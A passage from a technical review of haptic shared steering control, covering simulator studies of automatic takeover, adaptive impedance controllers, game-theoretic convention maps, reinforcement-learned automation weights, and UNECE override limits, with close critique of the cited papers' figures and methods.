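| Driver alone | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | not applicable |
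| Automation alone | 0 of 24 | not applicable | 6 of 6 |
| Automatic takeover | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Button to switch automation on and off | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

Automatic takeover prevented most crashes into obstacles hidden from the driver, but fewer than the other two schemes did. When the automation intervened, drivers were often unwilling to let go of the wheel. Some steered into the obstacle they couldn't see, and others avoided it late and clumsily.

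The design of the takeover partly explains this. The motor's response to a given steering error was less than 40% stronger than under haptic shared control, so a determined driver could still resist it. The drivers had also been steering alone until then, whereas under the button scheme the automation was already steering and they let it continue. Drivers can easily mistake a sudden torque for a fault when the wheel has been passive for a minute. Automation that may need to gain control should therefore probably keep some torque on the wheel beforehand, so that drivers are used to it.

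The takeover system only acted on obstacles it had detected, so when the automation missed an obstacle, the drivers were steering alone. The zero in the last column therefore doesn't show that gaining control works in those cases.

Under the other two schemes, the automation kept steering straight on when it missed an obstacle. Drivers nearly always avoided the obstacle, but they started later. Under haptic shared control, the car was a metre off the centreline 12.1 metres before an obstacle that both the driver and the automation could detect, and 9.7 metres before one that the automation had missed. The simulated car travelled at 10 metres per second, so the delay was about a quarter of a second. With the button, it was about a third of a second.

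Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that drivers relied on the automation to react and that it held the wheel too stiffly. They also note that misses would be much rarer in real driving. Their drivers knew that the automation would miss two of the ten obstacles in each run, and a driver whose automation has missed nothing for months will probably react more slowly.

### A controller that adjusts its own impedance

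A fixed stiffness is bound to be wrong for some of these conflicts. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, designed a controller that raises and lowers the automation's impedance during a manoeuvre. It leaves the automation's intent alone, so it can yield or gain control but can't change path. In their simulations, it repeats these steps every hundredth of a second:

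1. It takes in the wheel angle, the differential torque, and the intent and impedance of each agent. Other software has to estimate the driver's intent and impedance.
2. It predicts how the wheel will move over the next tenth of a second if the automation's stiffness and damping change in a particular way.
3. It gives the prediction a cost.
4. It looks for the change with the lowest cost, applies the first part of it and starts again.

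The cost has three terms, which the controller adds up over the tenth of a second:

w₁·|θH − θ| + w₂·|θA − θ| + w₃·|τ|

As before, θ is the wheel angle and θH and θA are the two intents, while τ is the differential torque. The first term penalises steering away from the driver's intent, the second penalises steering away from the automation's intent, and the third penalises pulling against each other. (The formula shows simple weighted sizes. The paper uses a more general notation.)

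The weights decide whether the automation yields or gains control.

| | w₁ (driver's intent) | w₂ (automation's intent) | w₃ (differential torque) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gaining control | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The balance of torques on a resting wheel shows why these weights work. Suppose the intents are again +10° and −10°, converted to radians, and the controller uses the yielding weights. The driver's stiffness is 1 Nm per radian, the higher of the two values in the simulations. If the automation is equally stiff, the cost at any moment is 0.17. If it softens to 0.1 Nm per radian, the cost falls to 0.03. Both of the remaining terms shrink as the automation softens, so the cost is lowest when the automation's stiffness is zero.

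If the driver's stiffness is only 0.1 and the controller uses the weights for gaining control, an equally soft automation has a cost of 0.14. Raising the automation's stiffness to 1 lowers the cost to 0.03, because the wheel moves close to the automation's intent. The differential torque nearly doubles, but it has a low weight.

The stiffness changes gradually, which is meant to make the handover smooth. If the controller does nothing, the stiffness decays by 63% each second, and the controller can speed up this decay or work against it. The calculation is fast because the solver tracks how the best solution shifts from one moment to the next instead of solving the whole problem again. Izadi ran a version of the controller on two cheap microcontrollers, and both finished within the two milliseconds available.

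The simulations paired a stiff or soft driver with automation that aimed to pass on either the same side as the driver or the opposite side. When the sides differed, the adaptive controller yielded to a stiff driver and overrode a soft one, whereas equal, fixed impedances left the wheel near the centre. The controller also softened for a stiff driver when the sides matched, which lowered the differential torque but withdrew help that the driver might have welcomed.

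The most important decision is the choice of weights, which a rule makes outside the cost function. If the driver's arms are stiff, the rule treats the driver's steering as sufficient and the automation yields. If they are soft, the automation gains control.

In the simulations, a driver with stiff arms got the wheel close to the intended angle. When the simulated driver steered alone, the average gap between the intended and actual angle fell from 0.23 to 0.04 radians as the arms stiffened. But the intended angle might be too small to miss the obstacle, or the driver might not have seen it. The controller's prediction doesn't help, because it extends only a tenth of a second ahead, and a car travelling at 13 metres per second covers 1.3 metres in that time.

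The Michigan drivers who hit hidden obstacles were holding on to the wheel while the automation tried to steer around the obstacles. If they were gripping it hard, this rule would have classified them as capable and the automation would have yielded. A designer should add a separate check for whether the driver's course leads to a collision, and that check should override the stiffness estimate.

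### Twenty-seven drivers and three schemes

Izadi then tested the adaptive controller with 27 people in a driving simulator. Each run had ten obstacles, which came into view about three seconds ahead. At each obstacle, a sign showed the driver which side to take and whether to hold the wheel tightly or loosely. The automation planned to pass on the same side as the driver at four obstacles and on the opposite side at six.

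Everyone drove twice under each of three schemes, which gave 540 obstacles per scheme. The schemes differed in how they weighted the two intents:

- The assistive scheme always gave the driver's intent a weight of 0.9 and the automation's 0.1.
- The active-safety scheme reversed these weights.
- The adaptive scheme set the weights from the driver's grip, which a force sensor on the wheel measured. The driver's intent had a weight of 0.01 at the loosest of five grip levels and 0.99 at the tightest.

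Grip force stood in for the impedance of the driver's arms, which is hard to measure while someone is driving. Izadi scaled grip force to each person's weakest and strongest grip in trial runs, then assigned a fixed stiffness and damping to each of the five levels.

The table gives the number of obstacles hit.

| | Assistive | Adaptive | Active-safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, tight grip (108 obstacles) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
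| Same side, loose grip (108) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite sides, tight grip (162) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Opposite sides, loose grip (162) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **All (540)** | **12 (2.2%)** | **6 (1.1%)** | **15 (2.8%)** |

The dissertation reports four hits (0.7%) for the adaptive scheme, but its own breakdown adds up to six. It also reports that the adaptive scheme's advantage over each of the others was highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. If two schemes were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as six hits against twelve would occur by chance about 25% of the time, and one at least as uneven as six against fifteen about 8% of the time. Although these rough calculations ignore that each person drove under every scheme, they suggest that the advantage is promising but not yet established.

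Some of the crash counts are also odd, because conflict between driver and automation can't explain them. With a tight grip, the assistive scheme produced more hits when the two agreed than when they disagreed, although they agreed on fewer obstacles.

The adaptive scheme did worst when the driver held the wheel loosely and wanted to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from the automation. It treats a loose grip as a lack of confidence, so it stiffens against a driver who has seen the obstacle and picked a workable path. Given these mechanics, trouble is likely in that situation, but five collisions are too few to confirm it.

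Other measures give a fuller picture of how the cars passed the obstacles.

| Average | Assistive | Adaptive | Active-safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak differential torque (thousandths of a Nm) | 27.95 | 30.09 | 34.96 |
| Lateral deviation from the centreline (m, root mean square) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Greatest clearance from the obstacle's safety boundary (m) | 1.27 | 1.48 | 0.96 |
| Distance at which the car had begun to swerve, beyond 15 m (m) | 1.65 | 2.51 | 0.99 |

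Under the adaptive scheme, drivers began to swerve earliest and left the most room. The difference was largest when the driver and the automation were aiming for opposite sides, where clearance averaged about 1.5 metres under the adaptive scheme and less than half a metre under the active-safety scheme. The adaptive scheme also had the lowest lateral deviation, which Izadi interprets as more efficient steering. By the dissertation's threshold, however, only the difference in deviation from the assistive scheme was significant.

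The adaptive scheme produced more conflict than the assistive scheme. Its torque was higher, although the dissertation's conclusion describes it as lower. A higher torque is expected, because automation that sometimes gains control will sometimes pull against the driver. If the unit printed on the plots is right, the torques were also tiny under all three schemes. A torque of 0.03 newton-metres is about a third of the pull in the yielding example above, so the study provides little evidence about a driver fighting a strong motor.

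The exact hit rates matter less to a designer than how the experiment was set up. The researchers gave the automation a model of the driver's path that included the side shown on the sign, so it didn't have to infer what the driver wanted. Drivers were also following instructions on the sign when they gripped tightly or loosely. A natural grip might reflect confidence, but also cold hands, habit or alarm at what the wheel is doing.

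No obstacle was hidden from the driver or the automation, so the study can't show whether a driver's grip can reveal that they have missed something. A good next test would combine the adaptive scheme with Bhardwaj and colleagues' hidden obstacles and let drivers hold the wheel however they liked.

### How far an automation may go

A UNECE regulation limits how much control the automation can gain by requiring Level 2 systems to give the driver a safe way to override or switch off the assistance at any time. It defines an override as any temporary intervention by the driver using the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering.

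The automation's actions must also remain controllable. Under the regulation, manufacturers must allow for the driver's reaction time, for example by limiting the steering output. The driver must command or confirm a manoeuvre such as a lane change, or at least get enough notice to react, depending on who initiates it.

The regulation still allows the automation to resist the driver, and requires it to try to avoid a collision, or make one less severe, when it detects the risk. The automation can therefore gain control to a limited extent. It can push hard enough for the driver to notice, but a driver who insists must be able to override it.

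The car manufacturers' organisation OICA reported a bench test of a 50-newton override force for several kinds of automatic steering, and all the participants agreed that they could handle it easily. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, like the ones in the Michigan simulator, 50 newtons at the rim is a torque of 9.5 Nm.

This gives a rough ceiling for the earlier example. If the automation had a stiffness of 30 Nm per radian and an intent of −10°, a driver who wanted to hold the wheel at +10° would have to apply about 55 newtons. Lowering the stiffness to 27 Nm per radian would reduce this to 50 newtons. But people testing a force on a bench know that it is coming, whereas a driver whose wheel suddenly pulls towards the wrong side of an obstacle has to recognise what is happening before using their strength to resist it.

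The requirements above come from the regulation's original version, which entered into force in September 2024. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists two later series of amendments and further proposals from May 2026. A designer should check which version applies to the car.

### The case for taking turns

All three responses assume that driver and automation should steer together. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) set out a dispute about this assumption, which grew out of ten years of classroom debates between them. They begin with six pitfalls of automation, including drivers losing track of the situation or of what the system is doing, and losing skill. One of them argues that haptic shared control could remedy these problems. Another replies that traded control is the more promising way to make roads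 safer.

Several of the findings above support the sceptic. Pairs in the Michigan simulator sometimes hit obstacles that either partner would have avoided alone. Drivers also resisted the automation when it was right. And a driver who has to keep both hands on the wheel gains little free time, however well the automation steers. If the automation can handle a quiet motorway by itself, having the driver steer too mostly adds opportunities for conflict.

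Supporters of shared control reply that traded control only postpones the driver's involvement until the hardest moment. The Michigan drivers who had to press a button when the automation missed an obstacle started to swerve later than drivers who already shared the wheel. Shared steering may also cause problems, such as drivers putting in less effort once they have help, which would weaken the argument that it keeps them engaged.

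The three authors end with a compromise, in which traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. This fits the simulator experiments, where obstacles appeared every few seconds and shared control did well. Because obstacles were so frequent, those experiments can't show which is best on an empty road.

Some lane-centring systems in cars on sale stay on when the driver steers within the lane, and others switch off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, calls the first kind cooperative. In *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used lane centring. Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative at the time, while Tesla's and General Motors' were not.

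Switching the system off when the driver steers may not prevent mode confusion, in which the driver is mistaken about whether the system is on, although this is one argument for doing so. In the survey, most owners in all four groups, including owners of Tesla and General Motors cars, thought their system stayed on while they steered. A driver of a Tesla or General Motors car could therefore nudge the wheel to give a lorry more room and then wrongly expect the automation to keep the car in its lane.

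The owners also watched videos of a motorway drive and said what they would do with their system on. In one video, a pickup towing a trailer weaved in and out of the next lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of their lane, and 48% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. The researchers adjusted the first figure for what people would do without automation, and the second for how often they normally drove hands-free.

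The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because few owners in any group wanted to drive past the pickup with no hands on the wheel (9% for Tesla, 11% for General Motors, 7% for Ford and 3% for Nissan). On an empty road, the two kinds of owner were about equally willing to take their hands off.

Mueller suggests in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that drivers may avoid steering if they have to keep switching the system back on. This is plausible, but the survey recorded what people said they would do. They had also chosen their own cars, and people who like to steer may prefer certain brands. The results support letting the driver make small corrections without losing assistance, as IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* also recommends, but they don't show that this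 prevents crashes.

Automation can also stay on without yielding. Mueller and colleagues report that some systems resist so strongly that drivers complain of fighting them. In response, some manufacturers make the wheel resist firmly when the driver starts to turn it, then quickly reduce the resistance as the driver keeps turning. The driver can briefly feel that the automation is steering differently, but can carry on if there is a reason to turn. If the driver has missed an obstacle, the automation would have to keep resisting firmly.

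## Predicting the outcome of each pairing and training the automation to change its path

Automation that changes its path to suit the driver needs a way to identify which combinations of preferences lead to good outcomes. In their 2023 paper, Izadi and Ghasemi computed the outcomes for a range of combinations, then trained a controller to move from a bad combination to a good one while the car approaches an obstacle. They did all of this in simulation, with a second controller in place of the driver.

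### Features for the task, weights for the partner

Like Shih and colleagues, Izadi and Ghasemi wanted to separate what depends on the task from what depends on the partner. Shih and colleagues' network had to learn this separation from its training partners, whereas Izadi and Ghasemi wrote it into the cost functions by hand.

The features are the squared distances from a path on each side of the obstacle and the squared steering command. They describe the task and are the same for every driver, while the preference weights describe the partner. The weights on the two paths add up to 1, so a single number describes which side an agent prefers. Both agents have the same weight on steering effort.

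None of the features measures how close the car is to the obstacle. The obstacle affects the calculation only through the two paths, which other software has already planned around it. The controllers predict only 100 steps ahead, which at the listed step of 0.002 seconds is a fifth of a second, or four metres at the simulated speed of 20 metres per second.

Izadi and Ghasemi sort automations into three kinds by comparing weights. Each kind has its own threshold, written ε.

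| Automation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | Its weight on the right is within εcoop of the driver's weight on the right |
| Uncooperative | Its weight on the left is within εcomp of the driver's weight on the right |
| Undecided | Its own two weights differ by no more than εundecided |

The sorting applies only to a driver who has picked a side, meaning the driver's two weights differ by more than εundecided. The paper leaves out undecided drivers for brevity.

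They don't give values for the thresholds, and some values give the automation contradictory labels or no label. If all three are 0.15, a driver with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has picked a side, and an automation with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 is cooperative, uncooperative and undecided at once. With the same thresholds, if the driver's weight on the right is 1 and the automation's is 0.75, the automation is none of the three. A designer can at least keep "cooperative" and "uncooperative" from overlapping by making εundecided no smaller than the sum of the other two thresholds.

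### Two ways to score a pairing

To score a pairing, Izadi and Ghasemi first find its Nash equilibrium. They then combine the driver's cost there, JH, with the automation's cost, JA:

cooperative cost = (JH + JA) / 2

competitive cost = (JH − JA) / 2

The cooperative cost is the average of the driver's cost and the automation's cost. The competitive cost is half the difference between them, positive when the driver's cost is higher and negative when the automation's is higher.

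Izadi and Ghasemi use both a cooperative and a competitive cost because the arrangement with the lowest total cost can be very one-sided, and a driver may not accept one that suits only the automation. Game theory addresses this with the cooperative-competitive, or "co-co", solution, in which the agents take the actions with the lowest total cost and whichever agent benefits more compensates the other. But this requires knowing the right compensation in advance or finding it by repeated calculation. Izadi and Ghasemi considered that impractical in a moving car, so they kept the two costs and dropped the compensation. They define a desirable convention as one with the lowest possible cooperative cost and a competitive cost of zero.

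### A version with one steering move

A game small enough to solve by hand shows how these scores behave. Put the right-hand path at +1, the left-hand path at −1 and the obstacle at 0. Each agent makes one steering move, θH or θA, and the car ends up at y = θH + θA. An agent i whose weight on the right-hand path is wi has the cost

Ji = wi·(y − 1)² + (1 − wi)·(y + 1)² + θi²

Multiplying this out gives a simpler form:

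Ji = (y − ti)² + θi² + (1 − ti²), where ti = 2wi − 1

The last bracket doesn't depend on the steering, so each agent behaves as if it had a single target, ti. The target is +1 for an agent that weights only the right-hand path, −1 for one that weights only the left, and 0 for one that weights both equally.

At the equilibrium, a small change in an agent's own move no longer lowers its cost, so the slope of Ji with respect to θi is zero. This gives θi = ti − y. In other words, each agent steers by the distance between its own target and the place where the car ends up. Adding the two agents' equations together gives

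y = (tH + tA) / 3

The table shows the result for a driver who cares only about the right-hand path.

| | Agreeing automation (wA = 1) | Undecided (wA = 0.5) | Opposed (wA = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's move | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Automation's move | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Car's final position | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Driver's cost | 2/9 | 8/9 | 2 |
| Automation's cost | 2/9 | 11/9 | 2 |
| Cooperative cost | 2/9 | 19/18 | 2 |
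| Competitive cost | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |

Even when the agents agree, the car stops short of the path at +1 because steering adds to each agent's cost. If they minimised their total cost together, the car would reach 0.8 and each agent's cost would be 0.2 instead of 0.22. At the equilibrium, each agent steers slightly too little because it counts only its own benefit from steering further.

Nash equilibria assume that the two agents choose at the same time. Ghasemi and Yeravdekar (2019), in *Modelling Non Cooperative Human-Automation Interactions in a Haptic Shared Control Framework*, also simulated Stackelberg strategies, in which one agent commits first and the other responds. In the one-step game, an opposed automation that commits first steers by −0.6 instead of −1, because steering harder would make the driver push back harder. The driver responds with 0.8, and the car ends at 0.2. Both agents'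 costs fall, to 1.28 for the driver and 1.8 for the automation, but the car is still much too close to the obstacle.

### Why an undecided automation is dangerous

Despite its name, the undecided automation in the table steers against the driver, and the car gets only half as far to the right as it does with automation that agrees with the driver.

This happens because the cost function adds up the squared distances from both paths, so its minimum is halfway between them, where the obstacle is. Someone who doesn't mind which side of a van to pass still wants to pass it on one side. Izadi and Ghasemi's simulation with equal impedances is consistent with this explanation. The automation, which had not settled on either path, left some differential torque on the wheel, and the car didn't follow the right-hand path that the driver wanted.

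One remedy is to count only the distance to the nearer path. An agent with no preference would then do equally well at +1 or −1. If neither agent has a preference, the game now has two equilibria, one on each side, and this is a coordination problem that a convention can settle.

The original cost functions do not have this problem. In the dissertation, Izadi lists conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, including that the costs are strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, and states that the steering game meets them. Once both agents' weights are fixed, the game therefore has only one equilibrium, and the pair needs no convention to choose one. The weights alone determine whether the pair goes left or right, so the more interesting question is how the two agents come to have matching weights.

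### The convention map

Izadi and Ghasemi plotted the two scores as surfaces over all pairs of weights, with the driver's weight on the right-hand path along one axis and the automation's along the other. They call this a convention map. A designer can use it to look up how well a pairing should work and which way to move the automation's weight to improve it.

Their description of the map doesn't fit their definitions, though. They write that the cooperative surface has two maximum points, one where both agents choose the left and one where both choose the right. In the one-step game, the cooperative cost is lowest at those points, as it should be, because minimising a cost that peaked there would drive the automation away from agreement. They are probably plotting a value, where higher is better, but calling it a cost. The axes are labelled V, and the dissertation uses the same letter in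 the controller's reward.

The competitive surface has a different problem, which is that a score of zero can mean either perfect agreement or head-on conflict. In the one-step game, the competitive cost equals (tA² − tH²)/6. It depends on which agent is more committed to a side, so it is zero both when the agents have the same target and when their targets are exact opposites.

According to Izadi and Ghasemi, the competitive surface peaks at both pairings in which the agents choose opposite sides. That can't be right when the agents are equally stiff and otherwise alike. If the driver and the automation exchange weights, JH and JA change places and the competitive cost changes sign. A peak of +1 with the driver going left and the automation right would therefore become a trough of −1 with the driver going right and the automation left.

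Unequal stiffness changes the picture. In the one-step game, let each agent's steering count in proportion to its stiffness:

y = 2·(kH·θH + kA·θA) / (kH + kA)

When the two are equally stiff, this is the same game as before. The driver in the table again cares only about the right-hand path.

| Automation's stiffness | Final position, agreeing | Final position, undecided | Final position, opposed | Competitive cost, opposed |
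|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the driver's | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | −1.46 |
| Equal to the driver's | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times the driver's | 0.77 | 0.01 | −0.75 | +1.46 |

The competitive cost does peak at the opposed pairings when the automation is stiff, because the driver loses every disagreement, but the same pairings have the lowest cost when the automation is soft. This fits another remark in the paper, that the direction in which the competitive surface curves depends on the impedances. The description of the peaks may have been true of only one of the three plots.

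The final positions follow the same pattern as the simulated car, which stayed close to the stiffer agent's path. Izadi and Ghasemi say that a stiff automation may cause discomfort but keeps the vehicle safe. It keeps the vehicle safe only if it has a good path to follow. When a stiff automation is undecided, the one-step car ends up at 0.01, almost exactly at the obstacle's position, even though the driver is steering right.

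The tenfold stiffness ratios needed to rebuild the map appear only in the paper's text. Its list of parameters gives the driver and the automation the same stiffness under both "active-safety" and "assistive". The colours that mark the cooperative and uncooperative cases also swap partway through, so the weights are a safer way to tell the cases apart.

### A learner that sets the weights of a controller

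To change the automation's path, Izadi and Ghasemi put one controller on top of another. The lower one, a predictive controller, uses a model of the car to find the steering that minimizes a cost function. The upper one, a reinforcement learner, sets the preference weights in that function. Because the lower controller already models the car, the learner only has to find good weights and doesn't have to learn how to steer.

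The learner uses a method called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits actions that can take any value within a range. It trains two neural networks. The actor turns a description of the situation into an action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action in that situation. Each network has three hidden layers of 100 units. Training repeats these steps:

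1. The actor receives the angles and speeds of the steering wheel and steering column, the car's sideways position, sideways speed, heading and rate of turn, and the stiffness and damping of both agents.
2. It returns the automation's weights on the two paths. The program adds some random noise to them, so that training also covers weights the actor would not have picked.
3. The predictive controller steers with these weights for a fixed interval.
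4. The program calculates the reward and stores the experience in a memory that holds up to 100,000 of them.
5. It draws 128 stored experiences at random and adjusts the critic. The critic's estimate should equal the reward received plus 0.9 times the estimate for the next situation.
6. It adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

The estimate for the next situation comes from separate copies of the two networks. At each update, the copies move only 1% of the way towards the originals, which keeps the critic's training target from changing abruptly. The formula printed for the last step adds two gradients where the chain rule multiplies them, probably because of a typing error. A standard description of DDPG is a safer source for programming that step.

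The fixed interval matters for steering because the automation can't revise its choice until the interval ends. The interval is 200 time steps in the list of parameters, or 0.4 seconds, in which the simulated car travels eight metres. According to the text, however, the predictive controller runs 100 times for each set of weights, which would make the interval half as long. At 0.4 seconds per update, a discount factor of 0.9 makes a reward four seconds away count about a third as much as an immediate one. The learner can therefore account for most of the approach to an obstacle, even though the controller below it predicts only 0.2 seconds ahead.

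### What the reward encourages

At each time step, the reward is

−100·|cooperative cost| − 100·|competitive cost| − |differential torque|

and the program averages it over the interval. The torque has little influence. One newton-metre of it lowers the reward by as much as 0.01 of cooperative cost.

In the one-step game, if torque is ignored, the automation gets the highest reward when its target is twice the driver's, up to the limit of +1 or −1. A driver who leans slightly to the right, with a weight of 0.6, is best paired with an automation with a weight of 0.7. For a driver with a weight of 0.8, the best automation puts all its weight on the right-hand path. The reward therefore favours an automation that strengthens the driver's preference rather than copying it exactly, which could be useful when a driver is hesitating.

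But if the driver has no preference, doubling it still gives zero, so the reward is highest when the automation has no preference either, and the two steer straight at the obstacle. The reward doesn't penalise collisions, so the learner depends on the driver having picked a side, and on that side being clear.

This gap is serious because hesitant drivers are among those who most need help. A designer could add a large penalty for coming too close to the obstacle, or use the distance to the nearer path in the cost functions. Even then, the automation would need a separate check that the side the driver chooses is clear.

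### What happened in the simulations

In the run that Izadi and Ghasemi describe most fully, the simulated driver preferred the left path, with a weight of 0.8, and the automation started with the same weight on the right path. The driver and the automation were equally stiff. As the car approached the obstacle, the trained actor changed the automation's weights, the differential torque fell to about zero, and the car passed the obstacle safely.

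They also point out that the competitive cost was zero after the change. In the one-step version, it is zero before the change as well, because the two preferences are mirror images. If the real surface resembles that version, the zero cost after the change adds nothing to the case for the controller. The cooperative cost is more informative, since it falls from 1.36 to 0.72 if the automation ends up with the driver's weights.

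It is hard to tell how strong the conflict was because the dissertation gives the plotted torque in units of 0.1 newton-metres, while the paper gives it in newton-metres, a unit ten times as large.

They then compared the learned controller with two others at each of the three stiffness ratios. When the automation was as stiff as the driver, or ten times stiffer, the differential torque during the change of path was significantly lower with the learned controller. When the automation was ten times softer, there was little torque with any controller, but the learned one kept the car closer to its reference path. The results are plots of single runs, without averages over many drivers or approaches, so "significantly" is based on how the curves look, not on a statistical test.

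Neither of the two methods used for comparison was strong. One never adapted and kept the automation's weight on the right equal to the driver's weight on the left, so the two were in conflict all the way past the obstacle. Almost any automation that responded to the driver would have done better.

The other followed a fixed rule that sets the weight on the right-hand path based on the differential torque. The rule divides the range from 0 to 2 Nm into six equal bands. The weight is 1 in the lowest band, falls by 1/6 with each higher band, and is 0 above 2 Nm.

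This rule has three weaknesses. First, it lowers the weight substantially only when the differential torque is large. In the earlier example, the driver and the automation had intents of +10° and −10° and a stiffness of 3 Nm per radian each. The differential torque was 0.52 Nm, which would lower the weight only from 1 to 0.83. The intents would have to be 76° apart to produce 2 Nm.

Second, the rule cannot keep the automation on the driver's side. If the automation moves there, the torque disappears, and the rule then sends the automation back to the right. The pair can settle only at a compromise where they are still pulling against each other. The learned controller can avoid this because the actor also receives the car's sideways position, so it can keep the car on the left even after the torque disappears.

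Third, the rule ignores the direction of the torque. A driver who pulls hard to the right would make the automation go left.

A fairer baseline would switch to the driver's side once the driver had pulled that way for a moment, then stay there until the car had passed the obstacle. An engineer could write that rule in a few lines and check it far more easily than a neural network. The simulations show that changing path is better than keeping to one, but until someone tests this baseline, they don't show that reinforcement learning is needed to do it.

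### Did the pair form a convention?

The adaptation in Izadi and Ghasemi's simulation is one-sided, although they describe it as co-adaptation between human and automation. The simulated driver's weights never change. They favour passing on the left before, during and after the manoeuvre, so only the automation moves on the convention map. The driver does respond to the automation, but only because its controller recalculates the steering as the situation changes. In the one-step game, the driver's move shrinks from 1 to 1/3 when an opposed automation switches to the side the driver prefers.

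The automation changes its weights during a single approach to an obstacle, but it has no record of what the driver did at the last one, because the networks stay fixed after training and the actor's inputs describe only the present moment. It would have to discover the driver's preference again at every obstacle by first pulling the wrong way, which a convention would spare the driver.

The networks learned by training with a program that simulated the driver. The paper doesn't report how many different simulated drivers the training included. An automation trained with only one simulated driver might have learned to always go left around obstacles, and in a test with that same driver it would look just as cooperative as one that adapts.

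The reward also depends on the driver's preference weights, which a real car can't measure. Calculating either score requires the driver's cost, which depends on these weights. In a simulation, the researchers choose the weights. The trained actor doesn't take them as an input, so it could run in a car without them, but it couldn't keep learning from its actual driver unless other software estimated them from that driver's behaviour.

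People may not steer as the equilibrium predicts, either. Mai, Daveron and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human-autonomy team steering behavior in shared-autonomy driving scenarios*, collected 150 runs from five drivers at three levels of automation. The drivers adjusted their own steering so that the combined steering of driver and automation kept following the same model. If drivers also did this at an obstacle, the car would end up in roughly the same place whatever the automation's weights were, and the driver would work harder. In the one-step game, by contrast, the final position drops from 2/3 to 0 as the automation goes from agreeing with the driver to opposing them. The study had only five drivers, and people may react differently to an automation that disagrees with them about an obstacle. Still, a map computed from equilibria could incorrectly predict how real pairings turn out,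 so a designer should check a few of its points with people before relying on the rest.

### What has followed since 2023

Izadi and Ghasemi treat the link between weights and conventions as a hypothesis. They planned first to estimate drivers' weights from the way they drive and to check whether those weights identify the conventions of particular partners. They also planned to transfer what the automation had learned to new drivers and tasks, and to test the whole system with people.

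They intended to try Bayesian optimisation to find the automation's weights. This method statistically estimates how well each setting will work and uses those estimates to choose the next one to try, so it can often find a good setting in few enough trials to suit a human driver. Izadi gives other reasons in the dissertation, including that the method can handle several objectives at once and respect constraints.

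The US National Science Foundation is funding this programme with $571,306 from June 2023 to May 2028. In *Learning and Leveraging Conventions in the Design of an Adaptive Haptic Shared Control*, Ghasemi sets out two objectives. The first is to learn the conventions that drivers and automation form and map them to outcomes. The second is to develop automation that can reach a desirable convention with its driver while balancing several goals. The project is meant to end in tests with human drivers, in a simulator with a haptic steering wheel and in a real ground vehicle.

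The foundation's public repository links Izadi and Ghasemi's 2023 paper to the award. But the paper reports none of the planned work with drivers, because the journal received it in June 2022 and accepted it in April 2023, two months before the project began. It is also the latest paper on conventions among the selected publications on UNC Charlotte's *Amir Ghasemi* page. The newer entries, from 2024 and 2025, cover freeway traffic flow and a trial of an autonomous shuttle. Because the list is a selection, it may omit papers, and UNC Charlotte's *Amirhossein Ghasemi* profile still lists shared control as one of two main research areas. With about a year and a half of the project left, the published evidence for the convention map comes from simulated drivers.

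*Reinforcement Learning-Based Human Like Shared Control for Driver Vehicle Interactions* (2025) also combines reinforcement learning with a predictive controller, and adds a method for inferring a driver's goals from behaviour. In simulation, the system reproduced human driving more closely than existing adaptive schemes did. The researchers also tested it at several speeds with real hardware connected to a simulated car. Reproducing human driving is a different aim from settling a disagreement with a driver, so the result doesn't show whether a driver and automation in conflict would come to agree.

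*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), from researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt with support from Volkswagen, is closer to the planned route. It uses Bayesian optimisation to tune a car's path planner from a person's feedback on how the car drives. To reduce the feedback needed, the researchers first gather data from a virtual user built from recordings of human driving and simulations.

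## Learning an individual driver's preferences

Izadi and Ghasemi could set their simulated driver's preference weights, but in a real car the automation has to infer the driver's weights from their behavior. Its designer has to choose which signals to use, which model to fit, how much data to collect, and how the automation should behave on the first drive, before it has any data.

### Which signals to use

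| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Path driven without automation | Which side the driver chooses and how much room they leave | People may steer differently when the automation is on |
| Torque while steering together | Where the driver disagrees, and how strongly | Low torque can mean agreement or inattention |
| Overrides and takeovers | Behaviour the driver would not accept | Drivers also override for reasons other than preference |
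| Menu choices and ratings | What the driver says they want | Few people can describe their steering precisely |

Torque is hard to interpret because drivers apply it both to steer the car and to oppose the assistance. El Amouri (2025), in *Driver Interaction*, studied 58 drivers on a test track and split each driver's torque into these two parts. A classifier used the parts and other measures, such as how consistently the driver kept to a path, to sort drivers into five groups: those who adapted to the assistance, those who persisted with their own path, those who persisted selectively, those who rarely intervened and those who seemed uncertain.

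Drivers who keep intervening are the easiest for a designer to learn from. A driver who rarely intervenes may have no strong preference, or may have one but not think it worth the effort of pulling on the wheel.

### Working backwards from driving to weights

Inverse optimal control takes an action and searches for a cost function that would make that action the best one, which is the reverse of how an ordinary controller uses a cost function to find the best action.

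Suppose a driver passing a parked van would ideally move 2 metres sideways but dislikes leaving the centre of the lane. If the driver moves d metres, a simple cost function is

J = a·(d − 2)² + b·d²

The weight a says how much the driver cares about having room, and b how much they care about staying in the centre. The cost is lowest at

d = 2a / (a + b)

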